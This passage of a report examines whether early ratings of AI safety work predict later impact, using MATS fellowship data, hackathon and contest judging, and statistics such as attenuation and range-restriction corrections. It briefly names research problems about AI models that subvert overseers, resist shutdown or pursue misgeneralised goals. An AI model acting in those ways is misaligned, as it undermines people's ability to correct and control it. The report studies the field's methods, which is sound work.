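# Do early judgments of AI safety research predict which projects later matter?

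## What early judgments are and how their predictive power is tested

AI safety research is work meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, but definitions vary in breadth. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field by Arb Research, covers only technical work to prevent large unintended harms from future systems, and sorts that work into dozens of agendas. These include interpretability (working out what a trained model computes inside), control (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers), tests for dangerous abilities, and mathematical theories of what an agent is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, also covers deliberate misuse and ways to make society more resilient to failures. Only about 600 people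 worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, so someone has to decide which ideas they work on.

An early judgment is a rating of a piece of research by someone who does not yet know its results, or who knows the results but not what they will lead to. Reviewers at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. At weekend hackathons such as those run by Apart Research, judges rate prototypes that are two or three days old, usually for novelty, likely effect on safety and soundness of method. Funders score grant proposals, and conference reviewers score finished papers before their influence is known. Readers of forums such as LessWrong, where much AI safety work first appears, vote on new posts, and a post's karma is the weighted total of its votes.

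Testing whether these ratings predict which work later matters requires comparing each rating with a measure of the work's importance taken months or years later. People in the field have no agreed unit for measuring that importance.

### What can stand for "it mattered"

The best result of AI safety research is a disaster that does not happen, and nobody can count the disasters that were prevented. Every follow-up study therefore relies on an outcome measure, which is something recordable used as a proxy for importance. A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a successful output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this as an open question and finds that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

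Publication is the easiest outcome for follow-ups to collect, because it arrives within a year or two and is either a yes or a no. It is also another early judgment, since the reviewers who accept a paper do not know what effects it will have. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes publication as a narrow outcome that misses some kinds of impact, and lists things that come between selection and a paper, such as the fit with a mentor and the jobs open to a fellow afterwards. An internal tool or an unpublished negative result that steers colleagues away from a dead end counts as a failure on this measure. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reports a similar bias in its own survey, which tries to include early, hard-to-describe work but mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about.

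Cit
ations have the advantage of measuring degrees of influence, since a paper with 400 of them plainly reached more people than a paper with four. But the count also depends on how many researchers later work on the same topic, and the popular topics in AI safety have changed quickly. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the most theoretical group, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent. (The percentages are unreliable for years with fewer than 50 papers.) An excellent agent foundations paper from 2020 therefore had almost no later work in its area to cite it, and a reviewer who rated it highly would look like a poor judge if citations were the measure.

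Lindner and Nakamura (2015) raise a further objection in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. Authors choose what to cite largely to persuade readers, so studies with strong positive results collect more citations than equally relevant studies with weak results, and some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be invalid. The paper's examples come from biomedicine, but authors in other fields have the same incentive.

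In retrospective votes, people judge value directly. Each year in the LessWrong Annual Review, users vote on which posts, all at least a year old, have proved most valuable, and a post that nobody cites can still win. But the voters belong to the same community that gave the posts their early karma. Early karma and later votes may therefore agree because people still like the posts they liked at first, regardless of whether those posts had any later effect.

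Expert hindsight means asking specialists to look back at old projects and rate what came of them. Specialists can recognise that a result was influential but wrong, which citation counts can't show. However, the method is expensive, and experts tend to form one overall impression that affects all their ratings. The mentor evaluations at MATS have the same problem, although they are made at the end of a fellowship rather than years later. Mentors rate fellows on four dimensions, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation.

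Adoption by developers, meaning that a company uses the method on a model that people use, is probably the outcome measure closest to the field's purpose. But adoption depends on cost and incentives as well as merit, so a good method can go unused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that in child safety the science is fairly mature while standardisation and adoption lag. Adoption is also rare, so nearly all projects in a sample of 80 would score zero, leaving very little variation to correlate with early judgments.

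So the measures that lie nearest to importance are the scarce ones, and most studies make do with publications and citations.

### Measuring the match between score and outcome

Predictive validity is the strength of the association between an early score and a later outcome. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) defines it for admission tests as the correlation between test scores and an outcome criterion. A correlation, r, ranges from −1 (a perfect linear relation in which higher scores go with worse outcomes) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect linear relation in which higher scores go with better outcomes).

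Citation counts are lopsided, with a few huge values, and judges use their scales differently from year to year. Researchers therefore often prefer a rank correlation, ρ, which ignores the sizes of the numbers and compares only the two orders. For n projects without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

Suppose judges rank five projects first to fifth, and the projects finish third, first, fifth, second and fourth, respectively. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and their squares add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. This is a modest positive relation, although the two orders look unrelated at first sight.

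When the outcome is yes or no, the usual measure of predictive power is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two projects with scores of 8 and 5 succeeded, and three with scores of 7, 4 and 3 failed. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

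Early judgments can seem more or less predictive depending on the outcome used to test them. For one MATS cohort, MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the scores of fellows' research plans had a rank correlation of 0.23 with mentors' later evaluations of the same fellows and 0.08 with whether the fellows went on to publish.

Reliability is a separate property: the extent to which independent judges give the same work the same score, regardless of the work's later outcome. It is usually measured by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the projects rather than from the judges or from chance. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of manuscript reviews and found an average of 0.34. Grant reviewers do slightly worse. *Why do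 reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. A reliability near 0.3 is therefore a realistic, perhaps generous, guess for one judge of AI safety work.

Two reviewers can disagree without either being careless, because they may notice different things in a proposal and both be right. Hesselberg and colleagues accept this but argue that disagreement still makes reviews unreliable, just as a thermometer is unreliable if two readings taken moments apart differ by three degrees, however good the reason. They also found that reviewers who habitually differ from their colleagues accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement, so removing them would do little to reduce it.

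### Noise on both sides

Unreliable measurement hides real associations. Classical test theory has a formula for the loss, the attenuation formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

"True r" here is the correlation one would see if both measurements were free of random error. Suppose judges' underlying sense of quality correlates 0.6 with real importance, which would be impressive. If their scores have a reliability of 0.3 and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.23. An evaluator who didn't correct for this random error would conclude that the judges know very little about which work is important.

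One can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root. *Comparison of different reliability estimation methods for single-item assessment* gives the formula in this form. The division also magnifies sampling error, multiplying any error in the observed correlation by about 2.6 in this example. The formula accounts only for random error. If fashionable topics attract more citations and judges also favor them, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to importance, and the observed correlation may then overstate how well the judges do.

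The fully corrected correlation of 0.6 overstates how well a funder can predict a project's importance, because it removes noise from the score and the funder has only the noisy score to act on. Noise in the outcome measure should still be corrected for, since it affects only the evaluation of the score. With one judge of reliability 0.3, the score's correlation with real importance is 0.6 × √0.3, or about 0.33.

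That part is curable, at a price. When several judges rate the same project independently, their idiosyncrasies partly cancel in the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges, each with reliability R:

reliability of average = k × R ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R).

With R at 0.3, the average of four judges' scores has a reliability of 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63, and its correlation with importance is about 0.48, up from 0.33 for one judge. Each additional judge adds less, and it takes seven to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". Averaged scores at the Norwegian funders had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the cancer charity would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, a health funder, fourteen. The formula assumes that the judges do not confer. Panellists who talk before scoring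 will agree more, but some of that agreement comes from adopting the most confident panellist's view.

No number of judges takes the figure above 0.6. Averaging removes the errors that judges make separately and leaves untouched the ones they share.

### Following up only the winners

Most follow-ups cover only projects that someone chose to support, because the others often never took place. This causes range restriction, meaning that the scores in the sample run only from high to very high and so can explain less of the variation in outcomes.

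Under normal distributions the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among the projects followed up, divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Then

observed r = u × true r ÷ √(1 − true r² + u² × true r²).

If the follow-up covers only the top fifth by score, u is about 0.47, and a true correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.187 ÷ 0.935, or 0.20. Restricting the follow-up this way halves the correlation even if the judges make no mistakes.

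In real cases, the correlation can fall further than the formula above predicts. Lindner and Nakamura describe a screening test for trainee pilots by the psychologist Robert Thorndike. Its scores correlated 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent with the best scores. The formula gives about 0.34 for that group, so something besides the narrowed range also lowered the correlation. One possible cause is that completion is a yes-or-no outcome, and nearly all strong candidates complete the training.

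Thorndike also worked out how to undo the damage. As Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, set it out, with S for the standard deviation of scores among all applicants and s for that among the selected,

true r = (S/s) × observed r ÷ √(1 + observed r² × (S²/s² − 1)).

If the observed correlation is 0.20 and the standard deviation of scores among all applicants (S) is 2.14 times that among accepted applicants, the corrected correlation is 0.40. The correction assumes that the outcome rises with the score in a straight line and varies equally around that line at every score. It also requires S, so an organisation that deletes the scores of rejected applicants cannot apply it.

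Funders and fellowships usually weigh a score against something else, such as a track record, which distorts the score's measured predictive power in a less obvious way than selecting on the score alone. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants with an entrance test that correlated 0.57 with later success and school grades that were unrelated to the test. They admitted the top 20 percent on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, because applicants with poor test scores needed excellent grades to get in. The test's correlation with success dropped to 0.37. MATS also selects on more than one measure. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers after several stages of screening and ranking. Anyone who got through with a weak score at one stage was probably strong in some other way.

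The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it ranks the people who passed it. Zimmermann and colleagues find that the fallacy is still common.

Measurement noise and selection both lower the observed correlation. For the judges with a true correlation of 0.6, noise reduces it to 0.23. If a study follows up only the top fifth of projects by the judges' score, it falls further, to about 0.11. With 80 projects, the 95 percent margin of error on such a figure is roughly 0.22 in either direction, so the study would report "no significant relationship" more often than not. A near-zero correlation from a small sample of highly rated projects is therefore weak evidence that the judges lack skill. It is also no evidence that they have skill, and correcting for noise and restricted range cannot establish a relationship when there are too few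 data to show one.

### What a weak predictor is worth

Suppose 1,000 projects apply for money and a funder supports the 100 with the highest scores. The scores correlate 0.2 with the projects' real value, and both are again normally distributed. How many of the ten best projects get funded?

The ten best projects average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in value. With a correlation of 0.2 between score and value, their scores average only 0.53 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 2.67), well below the funding line of 1.28. Individual scores vary widely around that average, so each of the ten has about a 22 percent chance of being funded. About two of them get funding, compared with one under a lottery.

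The funder selects twice as many of the most important projects as a lottery would, and if one outstanding project is worth more than fifty ordinary ones, that improvement justifies a great deal of reviewing. But the funder also turns away most of the best work, and a researcher whose proposal is rejected learns little about its quality. On average, the funded projects are worth 0.35 standard deviations more than the pool as a whole, compared with 1.75 if the funder had perfect foresight.

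Better scores help a good deal. With one judge, as in the example above, the correlation is 0.33 and the funder identifies about three of the ten. With four judges, the correlation rises to 0.48 and the funder identifies about five, but this takes 4,000 reviews instead of 1,000.

Published tables for personnel selection show a similar pattern. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell calculated what proportion of a firm's hires would be satisfactory if it used tests of various strengths. Investing in People's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* reprints the figures. If 5 percent of candidates would be satisfactory, hiring the top tenth on a test that correlates 0.15 with job performance raises the proportion to 8 percent of those hired. Allred's *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship* uses 1,000 hypothetical people, with the threshold for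 success set near the middle. With a correlation of 0.19, 67 percent of people in the highest band of scores succeed, compared with 41 percent in the lowest.

The AUC can make a predictor like this look better than it is. In the 1,000-project example, it is about 0.65 if "success" means being one of the ten best projects and about 0.59 if it means being in the better half. The predictor is the same in both cases, so comparing AUCs from two studies requires knowing how each defined success.

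### Scores that bring about what they predict

A high early score can help produce the outcome that a later study counts, because it often brings money, mentors or readers. Apart Research describes its programme as a path from hackathon through increasingly selective stages to a fellowship and peer-reviewed publication. If hackathon winners publish more than the rest, the judges may have picked the better projects, or the fellowship may have improved them. High karma likewise puts a post in front of more people, who can then cite it or remember it in the yearly vote.

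Funding can affect outcomes enough to make judges look skilled when they aren't. Suppose judges score 1,000 projects at random, and the top 100 get grants that raise their chance of publication from 20 to 60 percent. On average, 60 funded projects and 180 unfunded ones will end in a paper. Comparing the scores with publications then gives an AUC of about 0.60, which is in the range of a weak but real predictor.

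Acting on reviewers' criticism can also make their scores less predictive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiates with applicants over weaknesses that reviewers found, so the project that goes ahead may differ from the one that was scored, as Lindner and Nakamura point out. If the changes fix those weaknesses, a project with a low score can produce good results because of the review.

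Studying only funded projects removes much of the effect of funding, since all of them received some, but it brings back range restriction. Including unfunded projects restores the range but also brings back the effect of funding. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test would need funders to pick projects at random from the whole range of scores, let them run without repairs, and judge the results partly on whether they are correct. This is a lot to ask of funders, but there is a similar example in another field. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study of learner drivers in which those who failed the theory test still took the practical test. An easier method is to collect ratings and seal them until the outcome is known, so that nobody can act on them. This requires judges who will rate projects carefully even though their ratings won't affect any decisions.

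## Scores given in AI safety fellowships, hackathons and contests

MATS probably has the most detailed records in AI safety for comparing early judgments with later results. The fellowship grades its fellows' research plans, collects evaluations from their mentors and keeps a list of what they publish afterwards. MATS (2026) used these records in 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, to help redesign its admissions. The analyses are unsigned working notes on small samples, with no general correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

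### Grades for research plans

MATS fellows write research plans about halfway through the programme. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe how ten former fellows graded these plans in the winter of 2023–24. The graders awarded up to 20 points for the threat model (what could go wrong with AI), 40 for the theory of change (how the project would help prevent it) and 40 for the planned activities and outputs, so 60 of the 100 points depended on the case for doing the project. The median plan got 76 points.

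Later cohorts used different rubrics, so MATS compares only the order of fellows within a cohort. MATS found these rank correlations, with the number of fellows in brackets:

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor evaluation | Plan score and having published | Plan score and number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.23 (72) | +0.08 (76) | +0.03 (76) |
| 8 | +0.11 (98) | −0.03 (100) | −0.04 (100) |
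| 9 | +0.06 (86) | +0.04 (87) | +0.04 (87) |

MATS notes that the correlation with mentor evaluations shrinks from cohort to cohort. But each of these figures has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the decline could easily be chance. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation with mentor evaluations of about 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0 to 0.25. The pooled correlation with having published is 0.02, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.15. MATS's summary describes the correlations with publication as "generally positive", which is more favorable than the pooled result supports.

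Cohort 9 had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 fellows had done so. When so few fellows have published, even a good predictor looks weak. A correlation of 0.4 with the underlying tendency to publish would appear as about 0.26. Plan scores did no better in cohorts 7 and 8, and lack of time can't explain that. By the same date, 56 of the 73 cohort 7 fellows on the publication list had published something, as had 57 of 96 from cohort 8.

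The choice of outcome may explain part of it, because the list of publications counts papers, and a grader who gives 60 points for the safety argument is not trying to predict papers. An earlier survey of former fellows, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that their most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post.

The correlation could also be positive even if the graders had no skill, because their grades helped decide who got more time. MATS offers some fellows an extension of several months to finish their projects, and in early 2024 it chose them using plan grades, mentors' endorsements and outside funding. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, 36 of 50 applicants got in, and about 75 percent of those fellows published their work in some form. The publication list covers a longer period. In cohorts 5 to 8, 134 of the 179 fellows who took an extension had published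 (75 percent), compared with 69 of the 116 who did not take one (59 percent). If MATS kept using plan grades this way in later cohorts, high scorers would have been more likely to get the extra time. This would raise the correlation, but only slightly, since MATS's *Summer 2026* puts the recent acceptance rate for extensions at roughly 80 percent.

These results don't show that the graders were incompetent. Correcting for noise requires knowing how closely two graders of the same plan agree. If each plan had one grader with a reliability of 0.3, and mentor evaluations had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of about a third would produce the observed 0.13. Rocket and colleagues also found that mentors most often shaped their fellows' choice of project, and that some assigned the topic, so a plan's grade partly reflects the mentor's ideas.

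MATS offers three possible explanations. The newest rubric may measure something that mentors don't value, such as reduction of AI risk. The samples may be too small. Or graders and mentors may each be measuring something real but different. MATS recommends keeping the plans as an exercise for fellows but not treating the grades as a measure of how well the fellows did.

### What mentor evaluations measure

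MATS prefers the mentor evaluations for that purpose and uses them as the outcome in most of its other comparisons. Mentors rate research execution, knowledge of AI safety, domain skill and mission alignment. MATS measured how far these four ratings move together with a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ratings that captures as much of their variation as possible. If the ratings were unrelated, the best such sum would capture only about a quarter of the variation. In cohorts 6 to 9 it captured 62, 60, 66 and 69 percent (the summary's "60–80%" is too high). The four weights were nearly equal, so this sum is close to a plain average. These shares imply that any two of the ratings typically correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6.

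MATS attributes the pattern to the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences all the ratings. But the same pattern would appear if good researchers were better at all four things. Having two mentors rate each fellow without conferring could separate the explanations. If the cause is the halo effect, a mentor's rating of execution should correlate much more with their own rating of knowledge than with the other mentor's. If the cause is real ability, the two correlations should be closer.

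The evaluations are also a weak outcome measure because mentors are grading fellows they chose. Mentors grade generously, too. The average in cohorts 6 to 9 was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, which leaves little room at the top to separate good fellows from exceptional ones.

Some of the mentors' judgments are forecasts, so they can be roughly checked. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors said what each of 56 fellows could probably achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI lab, and nine could found a new safety organisation. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers the 36 fellows from that cohort who stayed on. About 57 percent of them published a peer-reviewed paper, and one co-founded an organisation. Among the 18 who answered a follow-up about five months after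 the programme, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI lab and had done so. The mentors look optimistic about lab jobs, though the comparison is a little unfair to them because they had a full year in mind and were judging what fellows could do rather than what they would do.

### Predictions from application forms

MATS also has judgments from before the fellowship began. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the analysts fitted a regression, a formula that combines several pieces of information to predict an outcome, to each cohort's mentor evaluations. The inputs were a coding test, level of education and counts of skills by level of expertise. For cohorts 8 and 9, they also had reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. R², the share of the variation in mentor evaluations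 that the formula accounts for, was 0.08 in cohort 7, 0.34 in cohort 8 and 0.26 in cohort 9. The samples were 57, 67 and 55 fellows. (MATS's summary says that application data explain less than 25 percent, which is true only of cohort 7.)

These figures overstate how well the application data predicts, because the analysts tested each formula on the same people they had used to fit it. With p inputs and n people, random numbers would produce an average R² of p ÷ (n − 1). If we count five inputs for cohort 7 and nine for each of the others, this average is 0.09 for cohort 7, 0.14 for cohort 8 and 0.17 for cohort 9. Cohort 7's result is therefore what we would expect from inputs with no predictive value. The usual correction gives an R² of about zero for cohort 7, 0.23 for cohort 8 and 0.12 for cohort 9.

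The human reviewers' scores are more predictive on their own than this might suggest. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that a model using only their four scores gets an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8 (86 fellows) and 0.18 in cohort 9 (59 fellows). After the same adjustment, both fall to about 0.12, or a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the reviewers' combined scores and the mentors' later evaluations. That is a respectable correlation among people who had already passed a demanding selection. If the mentors saw the review scores when they chose their fellows, some of the agreement may exist because the scores shaped their first impressions and those impressions lasted.

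In cohort 9, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average mentor evaluation of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. But when MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* added the referee's background to the four review scores to predict these evaluations, R² stayed the same to three decimal places.

For publication, MATS reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 across four cohorts, which look much better than the results above. These results also come from testing a formula on the people used to fit it, and the samples are small (42, 26, 21 and 87 fellows). A formula with nine inputs can separate 21 people into published and unpublished quite well even if the inputs are random. The confidence intervals are wide, and cohort 7's runs from 0.54 to 0.94. The samples for cohorts 6 to 8 also appear to leave out everyone who took an extension, since MATS lists those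 fellows separately. The most useful single input was the reviewers' score for publication record, so the safest reading is that people who have published before tend to publish again.

### The coding test

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a general programming test run by the company CodeSignal. The test predicted who got into MATS, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Among those admitted, its rank correlation with mentor evaluations was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in samples of 57, 70 and 71. MATS calls the finding robust after three cohorts and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

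That may be good advice, but three repetitions are less persuasive when range restriction affects all of them. The high scorers are also hard to tell apart. In the winter of 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues found that 40 percent of accepted fellows had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15 percent of applicants.

Selecting applicants on several measures at once can also make a test look less predictive than it is. The figures from cohorts 7 and 8 fit this explanation, since test scores correlated at −0.29 and −0.33 with mentors' ratings of mission alignment. It is more plausible that MATS and its mentors forgave weak coding in applicants who were unusually committed to AI safety than that programming skill makes people less committed. If so, the near-zero correlation with overall performance is weak evidence of how well the test would predict performance among all applicants.

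A mentor group that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly gave some applicants to MATS's cohort 10 a five-hour research engineering exercise. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares the results with MATS's composite score, which weights research skills at 50 percent, technical execution at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. The rank correlation was 0.05 among 87 applicants, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation with the exercise was slightly higher, at 0.15, though its interval also includes zero. MATS calls the comparison with the exercise its cleanest check against an independent measure, but cautions that all 87 applicants had already passed several rounds of selection.

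### A test of research taste

Applicants to Cohort 10 were also given a test meant to measure research taste, the skill of judging in advance which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing. They read about and evaluated an imaginary research direction in what MATS calls the nanobot scenario. Each stream (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) chose whether to use the test, and 393 applicants have a final score.

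MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the test predicted whether at least one stream ranked an applicant with an AUC of 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.69). Streams ranked 47 percent of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, 28 percent of those whose answers met them and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below. The composite score predicted ranking about as well, with an AUC of 0.62. The two scores seem to measure different things, since their correlation was only 0.03. Even so, MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the taste test to the composite raised the AUC by only 0.045, with an interval that just includes zero.

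The test is fairly consistent. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a rank correlation of 0.64 between the test's two halves. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the whole test a reliability of about 0.78, assuming that graders' opinion of one half did not influence their marks for the other. MATS treats this correlation as a reason to cut the test to one part, which would save applicants time but lower the reliability to about 0.64.

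The larger problem is that the outcome, a stream's ranking, is another early judgment, made before the applicant has done any research at MATS. An AUC of 0.63 therefore means that the test agrees somewhat with mentors, but it doesn't show that either can recognise promising research. The mentors also seem to have seen the test results. MATS flagged 24 applicants for misusing AI tools on the test. Their average score was 64, as high as that of the best group, yet streams ranked only three of them, and MATS infers that mentors disregarded the scores because of the flag. If mentors did see the scores, the AUC partly measures how much weight they gave them.

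A writing test for policy applicants did worse. The 16 applicants that streams ranked and the 66 they didn't rank had the same mean score (3.2) and median (3.5), although MATS's summary describes the ranked group as visibly better.

When MATS ran these analyses, cohort 10 was just starting, so it had no mentor evaluations or publications to compare with the taste scores.

### Judging hackathons

Hackathon judges have much less information than MATS's reviewers. One of Apart Research's organisers explains how judges apply Apart's usual criteria in a comment on Yixiong's account of running a student event. At a hackathon on the security of AI agents, judges considered whether the project taught people anything new about detecting dangerous agents, protecting against them or building safer ones. They judged methodology by whether the team had executed the project well, made its code available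 and produced results likely to hold beyond its own examples.

The criterion for safety impact was more speculative. Judges had to imagine the project fully realised and decide whether a world with superintelligence would then be safer, even marginally. The criterion therefore covered how valuable the project would be if it succeeded, but not how likely anyone was to finish it. A judge who followed the instructions could give top marks to an excellent idea that its team soon abandoned, and that score would count as a mistake in a later study that used publication as the outcome.

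Timing adds to the noise, because judges can be scoring a few hours' work. Apart's organiser says that participants often have no working code, or even an idea, on the Sunday morning of the event, and then win the top prize that evening. Participants also use the judging criteria to decide what to prioritise, which Apart encourages. This probably improves the projects, but it also means a high score partly reflects how closely a team followed the rubric.

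*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including Apart and MATS. None had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. The audit assessed whether programmes help their participants and did not examine judges' scores of individual projects. A comparison of Apart's scores with later papers would need to include low-scoring projects and account for the help Apart gives the teams it advances.

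### Judging contests

Contests usually have more careful judging. The AI Alignment Awards invited proposals on two open problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that won't interfere with people who want to switch it off. Excluding duplicates, there were 52 entries on goal misgeneralisation and 63 on the shutdown problem. Three junior researchers judged the opening round. They marked each entry on its understanding of the problem, the progress it would make and its understanding of the proposal's limitations, then averaged the marks with progress counting double. Three senior researchers judged the 15 best entries, with two of them reading each one, and awarded cash prizes.

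This data set is promising for a follow-up study, which could avoid range restriction because all 115 entries have scores, including the bad ones. The study could also check whether the junior judges, whose time is cheaper, picked out the same entries as the senior ones. So far, the scores have been used in an experiment that tested whether GPT-4 could identify the winners. The experiment treated the judges' choices as the right answers, so it can't show whether the judges chose well. One judge recalls that the best entry on the shutdown problem was far ahead of everything else in the contest. Judges can easily agree on an entry like that, so their agreement is little evidence of how well they can rank the rest.

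In the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022, entrants submitted tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. The organisers gave third prizes to eleven tasks and awarded no grand or second prizes, so we can't check whether higher-ranked winners mattered more later. Researchers at Google then ran the eleven tasks on models trained with five times as much computing power as the contest's models. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest models. The judges had correctly identified a pattern in the models they had, but for most of the winning tasks it did not continue in larger ones. The tasks may still have been worth rewarding, since it is also useful to know that a failure is temporary.

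### First impressions and the people who don't get in

Much early judgment in AI safety is less formal than this and concerns people rather than projects. In *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, Lawrence argues that newcomers should not take rejections too seriously, because application forms contain little information, people who do badly in one role may do well in another, and researchers improve. Thomas-Walters cites figures Lawrence collected from a senior researcher who compared initial and later ratings of 60 junior researchers' promise. The average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

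Whether 1.37 is large depends on how spread out the ratings were. If their standard deviation was 1.5 on both occasions, the initial and later ratings would correlate at 0.58, a good result for first impressions. If the standard deviation was 1, the correlation would be only 0.06. The same person also gave both sets of ratings, so reluctance to change their mind could make the ratings agree, and hindsight could distort any initial ratings recalled from memory.

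A commenter on the audit, who has rated hundreds of applicants and works with the training programme ML4Good, has a more favourable impression of selection. The commenter could not recall anyone admitted from the bottom tenth of candidates who later performed in the top tenth. But the bottom tenth of a 15-person cohort is only one or two people, so even if ratings were worthless, someone would make that jump in only about one cohort in seven.

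A student group at Yale University made a more systematic comparison for its fellowship on effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. Its organisers interviewed and scored between 22 and 40 applicants in each of five rounds, and later found that the fellows with higher scores had not become more engaged than the others. One objection is range restriction, which means that admitting only high scorers leaves a narrow range of scores and makes any correlation look weaker. The organisers accepted this objection for the two most selective rounds, in which they admitted about 15 people out of 37 and 40. If they had chosen the top 15 of 40 strictly by score, a true correlation of 0.4 would have appeared as about 0.23, which cannot be distinguished from zero with 15 people. The objection is weaker for the spring rounds, in which they admitted most applicants. But everyone they interviewed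 had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up, which may have removed the least interested people before the scoring. The organisers concluded only that their scores had not helped them choose, and did not advise other groups to stop being selective.

Thomas-Walters proposes that AI safety programmes use their existing records for a regression discontinuity design. Researchers would plot an outcome, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months later, against application scores on both sides of the admission cut-off. A jump at the cut-off estimates the programme's effect on people, since applicants just above and just below it are much alike. The same plot could also test the judges. The slope on each side shows whether higher scores go with better outcomes among applicants who were all admitted or all rejected, so the benefits of admission can't be mistaken for good judgment.

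Most programmes are too small to do this alone, and Thomas-Walters suggests pooling them. One commenter proposed randomising admissions for one cohort. A MATS staff member objected that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, that weaker fellows would waste scarce mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that a retrospective study would not require randomising anyone or changing any mentor's choice.

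MATS has no single cut-off for admission because mentors' preferences decide who gets in. For cohort 10, however, roughly the top 600 applicants by composite score advanced to the final stage. MATS has also used cut-offs to choose mentors. *MATS mentor selection* reports thresholds of 5 and 7 out of 10 on advisers' ratings, set partly because of how many fellows MATS could take. These ratings may be more interesting to follow up than the applicants' scores, because MATS bases its choice of mentors on experts' opinions of research directions.

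## Forum votes and prediction markets on AI safety writing

Forum readers score far more AI safety work than fellowships or contests do, because much of that work first appears as a forum post. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a survey of research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong for technical work, and 707 papers from the main preprint server for machine learning. Posts don't need a reviewer's approval, so karma, the score from readers' votes, is often the only rating they get.

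Some LessWrong posts get a second rating in the Annual Review, a year or more after the first, so researchers can compare early and late judgments of the same work.

### How the two votes work

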